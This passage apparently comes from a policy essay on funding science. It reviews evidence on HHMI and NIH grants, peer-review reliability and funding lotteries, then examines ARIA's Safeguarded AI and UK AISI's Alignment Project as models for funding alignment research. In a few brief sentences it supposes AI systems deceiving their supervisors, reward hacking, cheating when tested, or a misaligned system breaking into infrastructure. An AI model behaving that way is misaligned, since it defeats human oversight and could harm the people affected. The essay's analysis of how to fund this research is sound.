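The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly funds projects. Its standard grant lasts three to five years, and the panel that decides on renewal wants evidence that the project produced what it promised. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists instead. An appointment lasts five years, the first review is fairly lenient, and scientists can drop one line of work for another without asking permission. These terms are close to those that encourage exploration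 in Manso's model.

### Scientists with room to fail

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, followed 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing well, the economists compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, rather than with everyone on NIH grants. They used each scientist's earlier record, including publications and citations, to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint someone like them, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like probable appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed. If the HHMI group went from ten papers to fourteen and the prize winners from ten to twelve, for instance, the estimated effect would be two papers.

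By this method, HHMI's terms led scientists to publish 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. The scientists also produced 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before their appointment. Their topics changed too, with keywords that were newer and less like those on their earlier papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

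The change in topics is better evidence than the flops that HHMI's scientists explored more. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that HHMI did more than pick rising stars, who should have had fewer failures. But HHMI's scientists published 39 percent more papers, so they would have had about 39 percent more flops even without taking extra risks. The share of their papers that flopped hardly changed.

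It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the grant terms and how much from how HHMI selected scientists. The weighting can only adjust for what appears in a scientist's record, but HHMI's judges may also have noticed who had a promising result half finished, and those people would have done well on any grant. HHMI also gives its scientists prestige and generous budgets along with time and freedom, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Both the terms and the selection probably mattered, since picking strong scientists would not by itself make them change topics.

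HHMI also has an endowment, so no legislature can cut its budget halfway through an appointment. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News. A public funder can write a five-year term into a grant, but researchers who have watched a government freeze thousands of grants may not believe the funder will honor it. An alignment funder would also find it harder to choose people. HHMI appoints scientists with long records, whereas many mathematicians who could contribute to alignment theory have never published on it.

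### What reviewers' scores predict

Most public funders depend on reviewers to recognize good proposals. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well reviewers do this, using more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers. The link held among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, so reviewers apparently noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not show.

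Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a gloomier conclusion. Because NIH now seldom funds applications outside the top 20 percent, they looked only at the 102,740 grants that had scored that well. Within this group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent under random selection. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent led to no citations.

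The two findings are compatible. Even in the top fifth, a score ten percentile points better went with about 96 more citations on average, but the spread among grants with similar scores was around 600 citations. An agency that makes thousands of grants therefore gains something by following the scores, but an official choosing between two good proposals learns very little from them unless one is exceptional. Grants in the top 2 percent stood out, while those in percentiles 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart.

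Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so they cannot show what it missed by rejecting others. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a natural experiment that gives some evidence on this. When an economic stimulus law briefly gave NIH's heart and lung institute extra money, the institute funded 165 grants that it would normally have rejected, as well as 458 that met its usual standard. The two groups did not clearly differ in citations per dollar. This doesn't prove that they were equally good, but it is not clear that rejecting the 165 would have saved money for better work.

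### Why reviewers disagree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) simulated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found that the reviewers did not agree on which applications were better. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent about how many weaknesses it took to lower a score, but that number differed between reviewers.

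NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, and Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show why that matters in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*. They took 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, the reliability of a single review (the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications and not from the reviewers or chance) was about 0.4. When they kept only the highest-rated applications, the estimate dropped, sometimes to exactly zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same. Good proposals resemble one another, so most of the remaining variation in scores comes from the reviewers.

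*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81 or 82 percent of the time on whether a poorer application deserved money, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time on the top ones. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because a poor application can score anywhere from 2 to 5 and still count as unfundable. But reviewers seem reasonably good at spotting bad proposals and poor at ranking good ones, which would explain why Li and Agha could find a real pattern even though Pier and colleagues found none.

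A single review is a weak guide even across the full range. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed tens of thousands of reviews from four Norwegian funders and put the reliability of one review between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

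If a single reviewer's reliability is r = 0.23, the figure for Norway's research council, the combined score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.47. Eleven reviewers are needed to pass 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

A specialty like agent foundations may not have eleven qualified reviewers without a stake in the outcome. Bringing in closer specialists would not easily reduce disagreement, since specialists in the Norwegian data disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers. Reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less, so paying for more of their time may help slightly. Replacing a few eccentric reviewers would achieve little, because individual reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

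*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants. A group of experts, usually three, assessed each proposal separately and then met to settle on a score.

Discussion can also create agreement that means very little. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers started at 0.08. After panels discussed the applications, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was slightly below zero between them. Panel members had evidently persuaded one another without getting any closer to what another panel would decide. An alignment funder should therefore not take much comfort from reviewers agreeing after a meeting, and might learn more by giving a few proposals to two separate panels.

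### How reviewers treat new ideas

Disagreement among reviewers would by itself make funding random, but a bias against unfamiliar ideas would hurt neglected topics in particular. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's identities.

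Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Because proposals were assigned at random, the reviewers' expertise must have caused the difference, and Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more flaws. This eases one worry about small fields, that specialists will too readily approve work on their favorite topics. But alignment researchers would often recognize an anonymous author, and they might then judge a friend's proposal less rigorously.

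The result also means scores from different kinds of reviewers are not comparable. If learning theorists judge a learning theory proposal while generalists judge an equally good one on interpretability, the first will score about a point lower. A funder can avoid this by giving every proposal a similar mix of specialists and outsiders, or by comparing each reviewer's scores only with that reviewer's other scores.

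Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in earlier research. A little novelty raised the score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. They could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as length. They acknowledge that the most novel ideas might really be worse on average. Even so, a reviewer who scores a proposal on its most likely outcome will mark down an idea with a one in five chance of transforming the field, though such an idea can be well worth funding.

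Averaging reviewers' scores may add to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so an agency that goes by the average score will tend to reject them. One remedy is the golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer rescue a proposal the rest of the panel would turn down. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials in its 2027 budget request.

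Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected. Wang supposed that the conference had room for 10 percent more papers and compared different ways of choosing them. Papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

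This result weakens the case for favoring proposals with a high top score, as ARPA-E's managers do, and for any alignment funder that planned to copy them. It is not conclusive, because a reviewer with only one ticket would presumably choose more carefully than a formula that looks for gaps between scores. Wang also compared average citations, which reveal little about rare breakthroughs, and studied finished papers, which are easier to judge than plans. Still, the result suggests that a lone high score is weak evidence without a good reason behind it, so ARPA-E's managers may be right to spend their time on the comments.

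### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognize good proposals but not rank them, a funder could ask them only to identify the good ones and then choose among those by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20 percent of applications and that NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council, among others, have adopted some version of this. It also objects that a lottery among all proposals above a threshold can reject one that is clearly better than another it funds. Funding the few exceptional proposals outright and holding a lottery only for the borderline ones would mostly solve this problem.

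The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports results from a lottery that the academy began using in 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. About 60 percent of applications pass a quality check and enter the draw. Applications per round rose from about 600 to over 1,100. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent, but their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 percent. Most of the change in awards therefore came from who applied rather than from the draw.

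The trial has not yet shown whether a lottery funds better or worse research. The grants last up to two years, and the academy extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out. More applications also mean that more people write proposals that go unfunded, unless the budget grows too.

For alignment, a lottery would limit favoritism, since reviewers could get a friend into the draw but not guarantee the grant. But it would suit a program poorly if its projects need to complement one another, because the draw might pick three teams with the same idea. To reduce that risk, a manager could group similar proposals first and draw one from each group.

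Lotteries also create a fair comparison group, which most of the evidence on research funding lacks, and funders could make more use of this. Suppose an alignment funder has 40 borderline proposals, enough money for 20, and draws lots. Two years later, it could check what happened to the other 20. If 15 of them had gone ahead with money from a lab or a donor, the program's additionality would be low. If only three had, it would be high. Forty projects are enough to tell these cases apart, though far too few to show whether the lottery found more breakthroughs. Additionality is still worth measuring, and funders can hardly ever do so.

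### Judging what the money bought

The studies above that tracked research outcomes measured them mainly by citations, which suit a large medical field better than neglected alignment work. So few people publish on agent foundations that even a brilliant paper would have few researchers who could cite it. A funder that rewarded citations would gradually push its researchers toward crowded topics like interpretability.

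Milestones can also penalize useful negative results. Suppose a funder gives a team three years to turn debate between AI systems into a working method of oversight. The team instead proves that ordinary training will never lead the systems to the strategies that make debate safe. The proof could save other groups years of work, but the team would have missed all its milestones. The proof might not get many citations either, since researchers rarely cite work on approaches they have decided not to try.

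A success can also go unnoticed. A lab that adopts an outsider's method may not announce it, for the same reasons labs keep their own research private. It may combine the method with so many others that even its own staff can't say how much difference it made.

Some alignment research is for AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers can't test it on those systems, whereas DARPA's red team could attack the actual helicopter. They can use stand-ins, for example by asking people to supervise a model that knows more about a subject than they do. A method that passes such a test could still fail on a more capable system that tries to deceive its supervisors.

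A funder still has to decide whose grants to renew. Adoption by a lab is the closest thing to a market test, because the lab has to spend staff time and computing power on the method. The funder could ask the labs once a year, in confidence, which publicly funded results they had used and what they had changed as a result. But labs adopt what helps their products, so a funder that relied on this measure would gradually shift toward work the labs might have paid for anyway. Labs can also easily praise a government's program without having used its results. Even real adoption can be hard to attribute to a particular program. The labs might have adopted control monitors, for example, even without UK AISI's work on control.

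Replication guards against results that depend on a lucky run or the quirks of one model. The funder could pay a second team to repeat an experiment, preferably on a different open-weight model. For a mathematical result, the second team could check whether the assumptions hold in a real training run. The funder would have to budget for this from the start, since few researchers want to spend a year confirming someone else's work. Replication can't show that a result matters, though. Another team could rerun Brown and Young's maze experiments and get the same answer without learning whether frontier models behave that way.

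To give negative results equal credit, a funder could publish a list of open problems before making any awards, then count how many its researchers settle in either direction. On UK AISI's question about how fast a model can lose its safety constraints, proving that no useful limit exists would count as much as finding one. But whoever writes the list largely determines the score. Researchers will choose the easy problems first, and they may "solve" a hard one by adding assumptions that remove the difficulty. The list also can't include questions that no one has thought of yet, and one of those may turn out to be the most important.

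A funder could tell whether a program had built a field or only paid for some papers by counting the researchers who still work on the problem two years after their grants end, whoever employs them. The count is inexpensive and hard to fake, but researchers also stay on unpromising problems, especially when they have no better offer. The count would also miss people who leave for a lab and may lead it to adopt the method by bringing it along.

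A funder of neglected research should also worry if nothing fails, because the goals were probably too safe. HHMI's scientists had many flops as well as successes. The failure rate is useful only as a warning of this, though, since a badly run program will also have many failures.

Even with these measures, people still have to read the work and judge whether it was worth funding. They will disagree, just as reviewers of proposals do, so three readers per project are too few. But a program has fewer finished projects than applications, and it does not need an answer within weeks. It could ask eight or ten people about each project, including some from neighboring fields, and wait until five years after the award, when they would know more about which ideas had led to useful work.

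## Program records: Britain's Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project

Two British programs apply these ideas to AI safety, although neither is old enough for a five-year review. Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, lets one manager choose the problem, pick the projects and change the program's direction. UK AISI's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and charities, and invites researchers to propose their own projects. Most of the record comes from the organizations that run or pay for the programs, so it is more reliable on money and dates than on motives.

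### A manager's bet on proof

ARIA usually hires directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and expects the deadline to make them bold, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Each of the first directors defined an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for an area likely to yield breakthroughs, and then designed a program within it. When ARIA chose Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of HACMS, as its next chief executive, it had recruited 16 directors, launched nine programs and committed over £400 million.

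David Dalrymple, a software engineer who chose to work on AI safety, suggested in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) that scientific models of the world, combined with mathematical proofs, might let people benefit from powerful AI without being harmed by it. Dalrymple's program thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), objected that the usual safety tests only sample what a model does. A user may try a prompt that no tester thought of, or build the model into a larger system that calls it repeatedly.

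If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million tests without a failure, and the result holds only for conditions like those tested. Dalrymple wanted a "quantitative safety guarantee" instead, meaning a proved upper limit on the probability of harm for every starting condition in an infinite set.

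An invented example shows how a proof can do this. A power grid has k units of spare capacity and suffers a blackout if k falls to 0. According to the engineers' model, under an AI controller the grid gains a unit each hour with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3. Define a danger score of 1/2^k, which equals 1 in a blackout. The expected score an hour from now is

2/3 × 1/2^(k+1) + 1/3 × 1/2^(k−1) = 1/2^k

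which is the same as the score now. A score that is never negative and never rises on average can climb from a value V to 1 with probability at most V. So a grid that starts with ten spare units has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever having a blackout, however long it runs.

Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale, and it can serve as a certificate, something that is hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the certificate, and a small program that has been proved correct can check it. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads a project on supermartingale certificates, one of the theory projects that ARIA still listed as active in September 2026.

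The guarantee applies to the engineers' model, but not to the grid itself. If a hard winter made gains and losses in spare capacity equally likely, that capacity would be certain to run out eventually, even though the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which have to be written in a language that both humans and proof checkers can read.

Dalrymple called the full arrangement a gatekeeper. Frontier models would help experts describe the system and define harm in mathematical terms, then search for certificates. Engineers would retrain a powerful model into a controller that is easier to prove things about, and add a backup controller with stronger guarantees to take over when a proof fails.

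Dalrymple intended the gatekeeper for applications where scientists already understand the system and can predict it reasonably well, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, not for a general-purpose chatbot. The program was to end with a demonstration in at least one such field, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

A safe grid controller does nothing to restrain a dangerous AI system elsewhere, so the plan also depended on international politics. Dalrymple hoped to persuade governments and companies that they would not give up too much by using superhuman AI only inside such guarantees. In his simplified game-theory model, players could rationally agree to this provided the approach made humanity safe enough from rogue AI within 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

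### The parts of the program

The program had three technical areas, each meant to answer a different doubt. The first would build the modeling language, software and proof checker, in response to the objection that nobody can specify safety in the real world. The second would do the machine learning, in response to the objection that a provably safe system could never compete with an ordinary one. The third would apply the results for real organizations, which might otherwise ignore them.

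Funding terms varied with the type of work. Dalrymple expected theorists to change problems every quarter, or even every month, if something better came up, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results. That measure suits a small field better than citations do. The software and interface teams had a stricter schedule. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, listed £14.2 million for three to six teams over 27 to 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after the first 12.

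ARIA planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single nonprofit with strong security and a board responsible for weighing benefits to humanity against risks. It also planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months each to write full proposals.

ARIA began its work on applications with small grants. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams joined in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Those models are among the few concrete products that ARIA has described.

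### The turn of late 2025

In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose the nonprofit that would get the £18 million, but it stopped the selection. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives an unusually candid account of the decision. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that this was possible, and quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the decision on a call.

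Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills the nonprofit was supposed to develop would soon appear in ordinary frontier models, so spending £18 million on them would have added little.

ARIA then changed the applications area, dropping a planned second call for projects on physical systems such as power grids. Teams already funded could finish, and a few might get extensions. *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, says that events had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original demonstration was meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service, which mattered less once such services offered it to everyone.

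In May 2026 the program got a second thesis, written by Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that rapid progress at the labs led ARIA to move the £18 million into tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the program turned to making society more resilient.

The new plan is based on the observation that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can check it. Proofs like seL4's took experts years, and ARIA hopes that AI can make them fast and cheap to produce. Ammann wants a shared database where many agents can work on a proof at once, and where new theorems are checked before they are added. People would concentrate on auditing the specifications, because even a correct proof gives no protection if it proves the wrong property.

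The program's methods are being applied first to cybersecurity. ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million, equal to more than a third of the program's original budget, for work that ranges from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a continuing call in which teams work in eight-week sprints and a central red team attacks what they build. In SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether the methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K preparations.

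ARIA reports that the change of director went smoothly. Dalrymple stepped down after almost three years and stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann, the new director, had helped run the program since before it began, and the existing contracts for tools did not change. ARIA presents this as evidence that programs can continue after their founders step down. It was a fairly easy test, though, because Ammann already knew the reasoning behind each project. An outsider would have had a harder time, especially with the theory.

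### Flexibility or drift

On the favorable reading, ARIA worked as the ARPA model is supposed to. Staff at the US National Science Foundation hardly used the freedom they had, and ARPA-E's managers rarely end a project early. Dalrymple, by contrast, gave up a central part of his own plan before the money was spent, which must be harder than ending someone else's project. A peer-reviewed program would probably have made the award, because its reviewers would have been asked to choose the best proposal, not to consider whether the call still made sense.

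Cybersecurity also has a real connection to AI risk. Verified software may stop a misaligned AI system from breaking into a power station, regardless of the system's goals. At least one of the new projects, on containing AI agents, is close to the control research that UK AISI funds.

On the less favorable reading, the program moved from making AI safe to using AI to make other things safe. In the thesis, Ammann now treats alignment largely as something the program needs from others. Ammann writes that the value of AI agents in this work depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and lists among the open questions whether alignment methods will keep working as models improve. The new subject is also less neglected, since banks, phone makers and the labs will pay for secure software. Dalrymple expects the labs to use the tools to train their models, because a proof checker is much harder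 to fool than a set of test cases. That could reduce reward hacking, but it could also just make the models more capable.

The list of theory projects slightly supports the less favorable reading. By September 2026 ARIA had marked "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Vanessa Kosoy, as closed, while many formal modeling projects remained active. But several modeling projects had also closed, and a closed project may simply have reached its planned end.

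Changing course is not drift if a key conjecture turned out to be false. ARIA says that a hypothesis failed, but that hypothesis was about who would have access to dangerous AI, not whether gatekeepers work. Nobody has built a complete gatekeeper for a valuable real system and found that it failed. ARIA abandoned the demonstration because circumstances had changed, which is a good reason to change a plan, but the scientific question is as unresolved as it was in 2024.

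I think both readings are right, because they depend on different standards. ARIA exists to produce breakthroughs in general, and by that standard moving the money was sensible. For someone who wants alignment research to continue, the move was drift, and ARIA's design made it easy because its directors choose the mission as well as the projects, whereas a DARPA manager works for an agency whose mission is fixed. To keep a program manager on alignment, a government would have to write the subject into the mandate and leave only the methods open.

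The argument for ending the machine learning area may eventually apply to its replacement too. If frontier models soon become excellent at proofs, the labs may build their own proof tools without public help. ARIA's best answer is that it will give its tools away. A lab has less reason to maintain software that its competitors can use for free, and Arrow's case for public funding applies fairly well to such software.

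### Eight hundred applications to the Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with over £15 million, a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for a short expression of interest first. Applicants had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, another 500 for deliverables and dates, and 200 for the budget. They did not need a background in alignment. The institute planned to announce the shortlist on September 17, a week after the deadline.

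More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 made the shortlist. The first stage rejected about seven in eight applicants on the basis of a few pages each. This spared about 700 teams the work of writing a full proposal, and the biomedical evidence suggests that reviewers can recognize poor proposals. But if more than 101 of the ideas were good, luck probably decided some of the places on the shortlist.

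Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its plan with help from an assigned expert, called a "research sponsor". Peer-reviewed grant schemes rarely offer this help, which should be especially useful to a mathematician or economist who has a promising technique but doesn't know which alignment problem it fits. A panel that excluded the team's own sponsor judged the final version, which reduced the risk of sponsors favoring proposals they had helped write.

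Sixty of the 101 won grants. The guidance had scheduled decisions for November 2025, but the announcement came in February 2026. The winners were based in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February, new backers had brought total funding to £27 million.

Besides relevance, feasibility, innovation and a capable team, the institute looked for proposals that were "actionable", meaning that they had tangible outputs and a path to use, and gave some thought to the needs of industry or regulators. Neglected theory fits this criterion poorly, because a project on agent foundations can rarely name a company that is waiting for its results. The institute did fund a good deal of mathematics and learning theory, so the reviewers presumably did not apply the criterion too strictly.

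### What a grant includes

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, though the average in cash is lower if the total includes computing credits. The average grant is enough to employ a few researchers for a couple of years, but not to found an institute.

The UK government said at the launch that Amazon Web Services would provide up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. These are very useful to teams that train models, but teams that prove theorems have almost no use for them. Applicants who hoped to build an alignment business could also seek private investment. Most theory has no prospect of revenue, so this option mainly suits the work that least needs public money.

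Winners can also discuss ideas with an alignment researcher at UK AISI throughout the project. Newcomers may find this more useful than the computing credits, since it can stop them from spending a year on something the field has already tried. But this support also makes the grants depend on the institute keeping its experienced staff, and several have left to start Resolution.

The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. This protects taxpayers, but a small nonprofit has to cover salaries until the payment arrives, and exceptions require special approval. The arrangement could also discourage risky research if a clear negative result doesn't count as meeting a milestone.

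### Three funded projects

The UK AI Security Institute described three of the 60 projects when it announced the awards. The first is from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it separate facts from opinions. The project is an example of safety by design, an area in which the labs do little work.

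Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's board of expert advisers. AISI says that the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and separate reviewers assessed the full proposals, so there is no evidence that his position affected the award. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a public fund would do well to state which advisers recused themselves from which decisions.

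The second project belongs to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people behave well. A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. Bergemann, Morris and colleagues want similar rules for AI systems.

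They also plan to study "memory design". Developers can decide what an AI system remembers, whereas people cannot forget on command. An inspector could, for instance, offer a system the same chance to cheat a hundred times, without it knowing about the other times. Economists have had little reason to study workers whose memory can be controlled, so the work could be new to economics as well as useful for alignment.

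Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford lead the third. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but when many sets of weights fit the training data, nobody can predict which set an optimizer will find. Silverstein and a colleague have designed an optimizer whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from models that merely look aligned.

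This is directly relevant to the neglected question of how good behavior in training carries over to new situations. But the team will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, labs would have good reason to adopt it and might have paid for that part of the work themselves.

The announcement describes plans, and the awards were less than ten months old in early December 2026. It is too soon to expect much from any of the projects, so a lack of results so far should not count against the fund.

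### The second round

At the February announcement, the government and the institute said that a second round would open in the summer. In March, The Alignment Project still listed applications as "expected to reopen in summer 2026". By August, UK AISI had replaced this with a notice that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. The notice gives no reason and refers readers to the institute's grants page for news of other academic grants.

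At the end of May, UK AISI's *Grants* page listed two older and smaller schemes and still advertised a webinar that had taken place in June 2025. The larger scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Its total budget is £5 million, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. It covers human oversight of autonomous systems, but also misuse of AI and attacks on it. Unusually, it explicitly requires applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

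The other scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, was the institute's first. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, it gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect institutions such as hospitals and financial markets as they adopt AI. This work is useful, but it is not alignment. Repeating both schemes in full would provide at most £9 million, only part of it for alignment, compared with £27 million from the Alignment Project.

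The missing round matters more than the sum suggests. A researcher who planned to revise a rejected proposal over the spring had no funding call to submit it to. A university deciding whether to hire in alignment theory learned that the largest public call for such work might not reopen. The institute may well offer something better later, but people who need a salary in the meantime will take other jobs.

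### Money from the labs

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund, or roughly 12 grants of average size. Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute. Companies could use their contributions to steer public research away from questions they dislike, or toward ones that help their products.

OpenAI answers that its money did not create or influence the selection process, and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could afford. The timing supports this, because OpenAI joined after the shortlisted teams had submitted their proposals. The company also says it wants research it doesn't control because work "uncorrelated" with its own will be especially valuable if today's dominant methods fail to scale.

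The fund's rules are less reassuring than OpenAI's statement. According to the application guidance, each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria, and these reviews inform the final decisions. Anthropic was a backer from the start, so it could have used this right in the first round. There is no evidence that it did, or that any lab blocked a project. Still, letting labs influence funding decisions is a weakness in the rules even if none has exploited it, and OpenAI could use the same right in a second round despite having joined late.

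Donors can also influence research without asking for anything. An institute that hopes for another £5.6 million may hesitate to fund a study that embarrasses the donor, and applicants may guess this and propose something else. The fund's remit already excludes much of the research that labs would find most awkward. It pays for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems, but not for investigations of how products now on sale have harmed their users. That gap doesn't imply that the labs influenced the remit, but some other public funder has to fill it.

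I would still take the money, because twelve more projects are worth having. The institute could make the arrangement safer by keeping companies out of scoring altogether and publishing how much each one gives. It could also ask for several years' money in advance, so that a donor who disliked one year's awards could not withhold money from the next year's.

### Money, direction and people

ARIA does better on the first test of sustaining research, which is whether the money outlasts one round. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, and it has kept its budget through changes of director, chief executive and plan. What happens afterward is uncertain. Ammann's thesis leaves open who will maintain the tools and whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. ARIA has also folded Dalrymple's opportunity space into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere,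 though it says the old remit continues in full and no active funding was affected.

The Alignment Project fails this test for now. By 2026 it had 16 backers, including agencies in three countries, but it still missed the promised date for a second round. Neural network research survived in Canada partly because it had several sources of money, and each could continue when another stopped. When sources are pooled in a fund with a single organizer, they may all stop together.

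The results are reversed for research direction. The Alignment Project has stayed with alignment, and its remit makes it hard to do anything else. No manager can quickly redirect 60 separate grants to a new subject. If one of the project's assumptions becomes outdated, as Dalrymple's did, dozens of teams may keep working from it until their money runs out. Safeguarded AI can respond within days, and as a result it no longer mainly studies how to make frontier AI safe.

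Neither program has published the figures needed to judge whether it keeps researchers in the field. Many of ARIA's theorists worked on category theory or verification before the program and could return to those subjects without changing jobs. Its new cybersecurity teams have even less reason to think of themselves as alignment researchers. The Alignment Project has attracted well-known newcomers, but Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli all have established careers in other subjects. They will have other work if their grants end, so whether they stay in alignment will depend on how interesting they have come to find it.

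UK AISI could study whether its grants help keep teams working on alignment by checking in 2028 who is still doing so, both among the winners and among the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down. This would take little more than 101 emails, one to each team. The comparison would be less fair than if a lottery had chosen the winners, because the winners presumably had better proposals.

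## Workforce data: hiring and keeping alignment researchers outside the labs

Whether the Alignment Project's teams stay in alignment will depend partly on who else wants to hire them. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020.

That rise seems to have stopped. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, while the share going to industry stayed flat. Stanford HAI also says that all of the growth went to academia, which cannot be true of the number of people if industry's share did not change. For example, if 70 of 100 graduates joined companies in 2022, a flat share would mean about 85 of 122 did in 2024, so companies would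 have taken 15 of the extra 22. Academia's share probably grew at the expense of government and other employers. Universities' share is no longer falling, but companies still get more new researchers each year.

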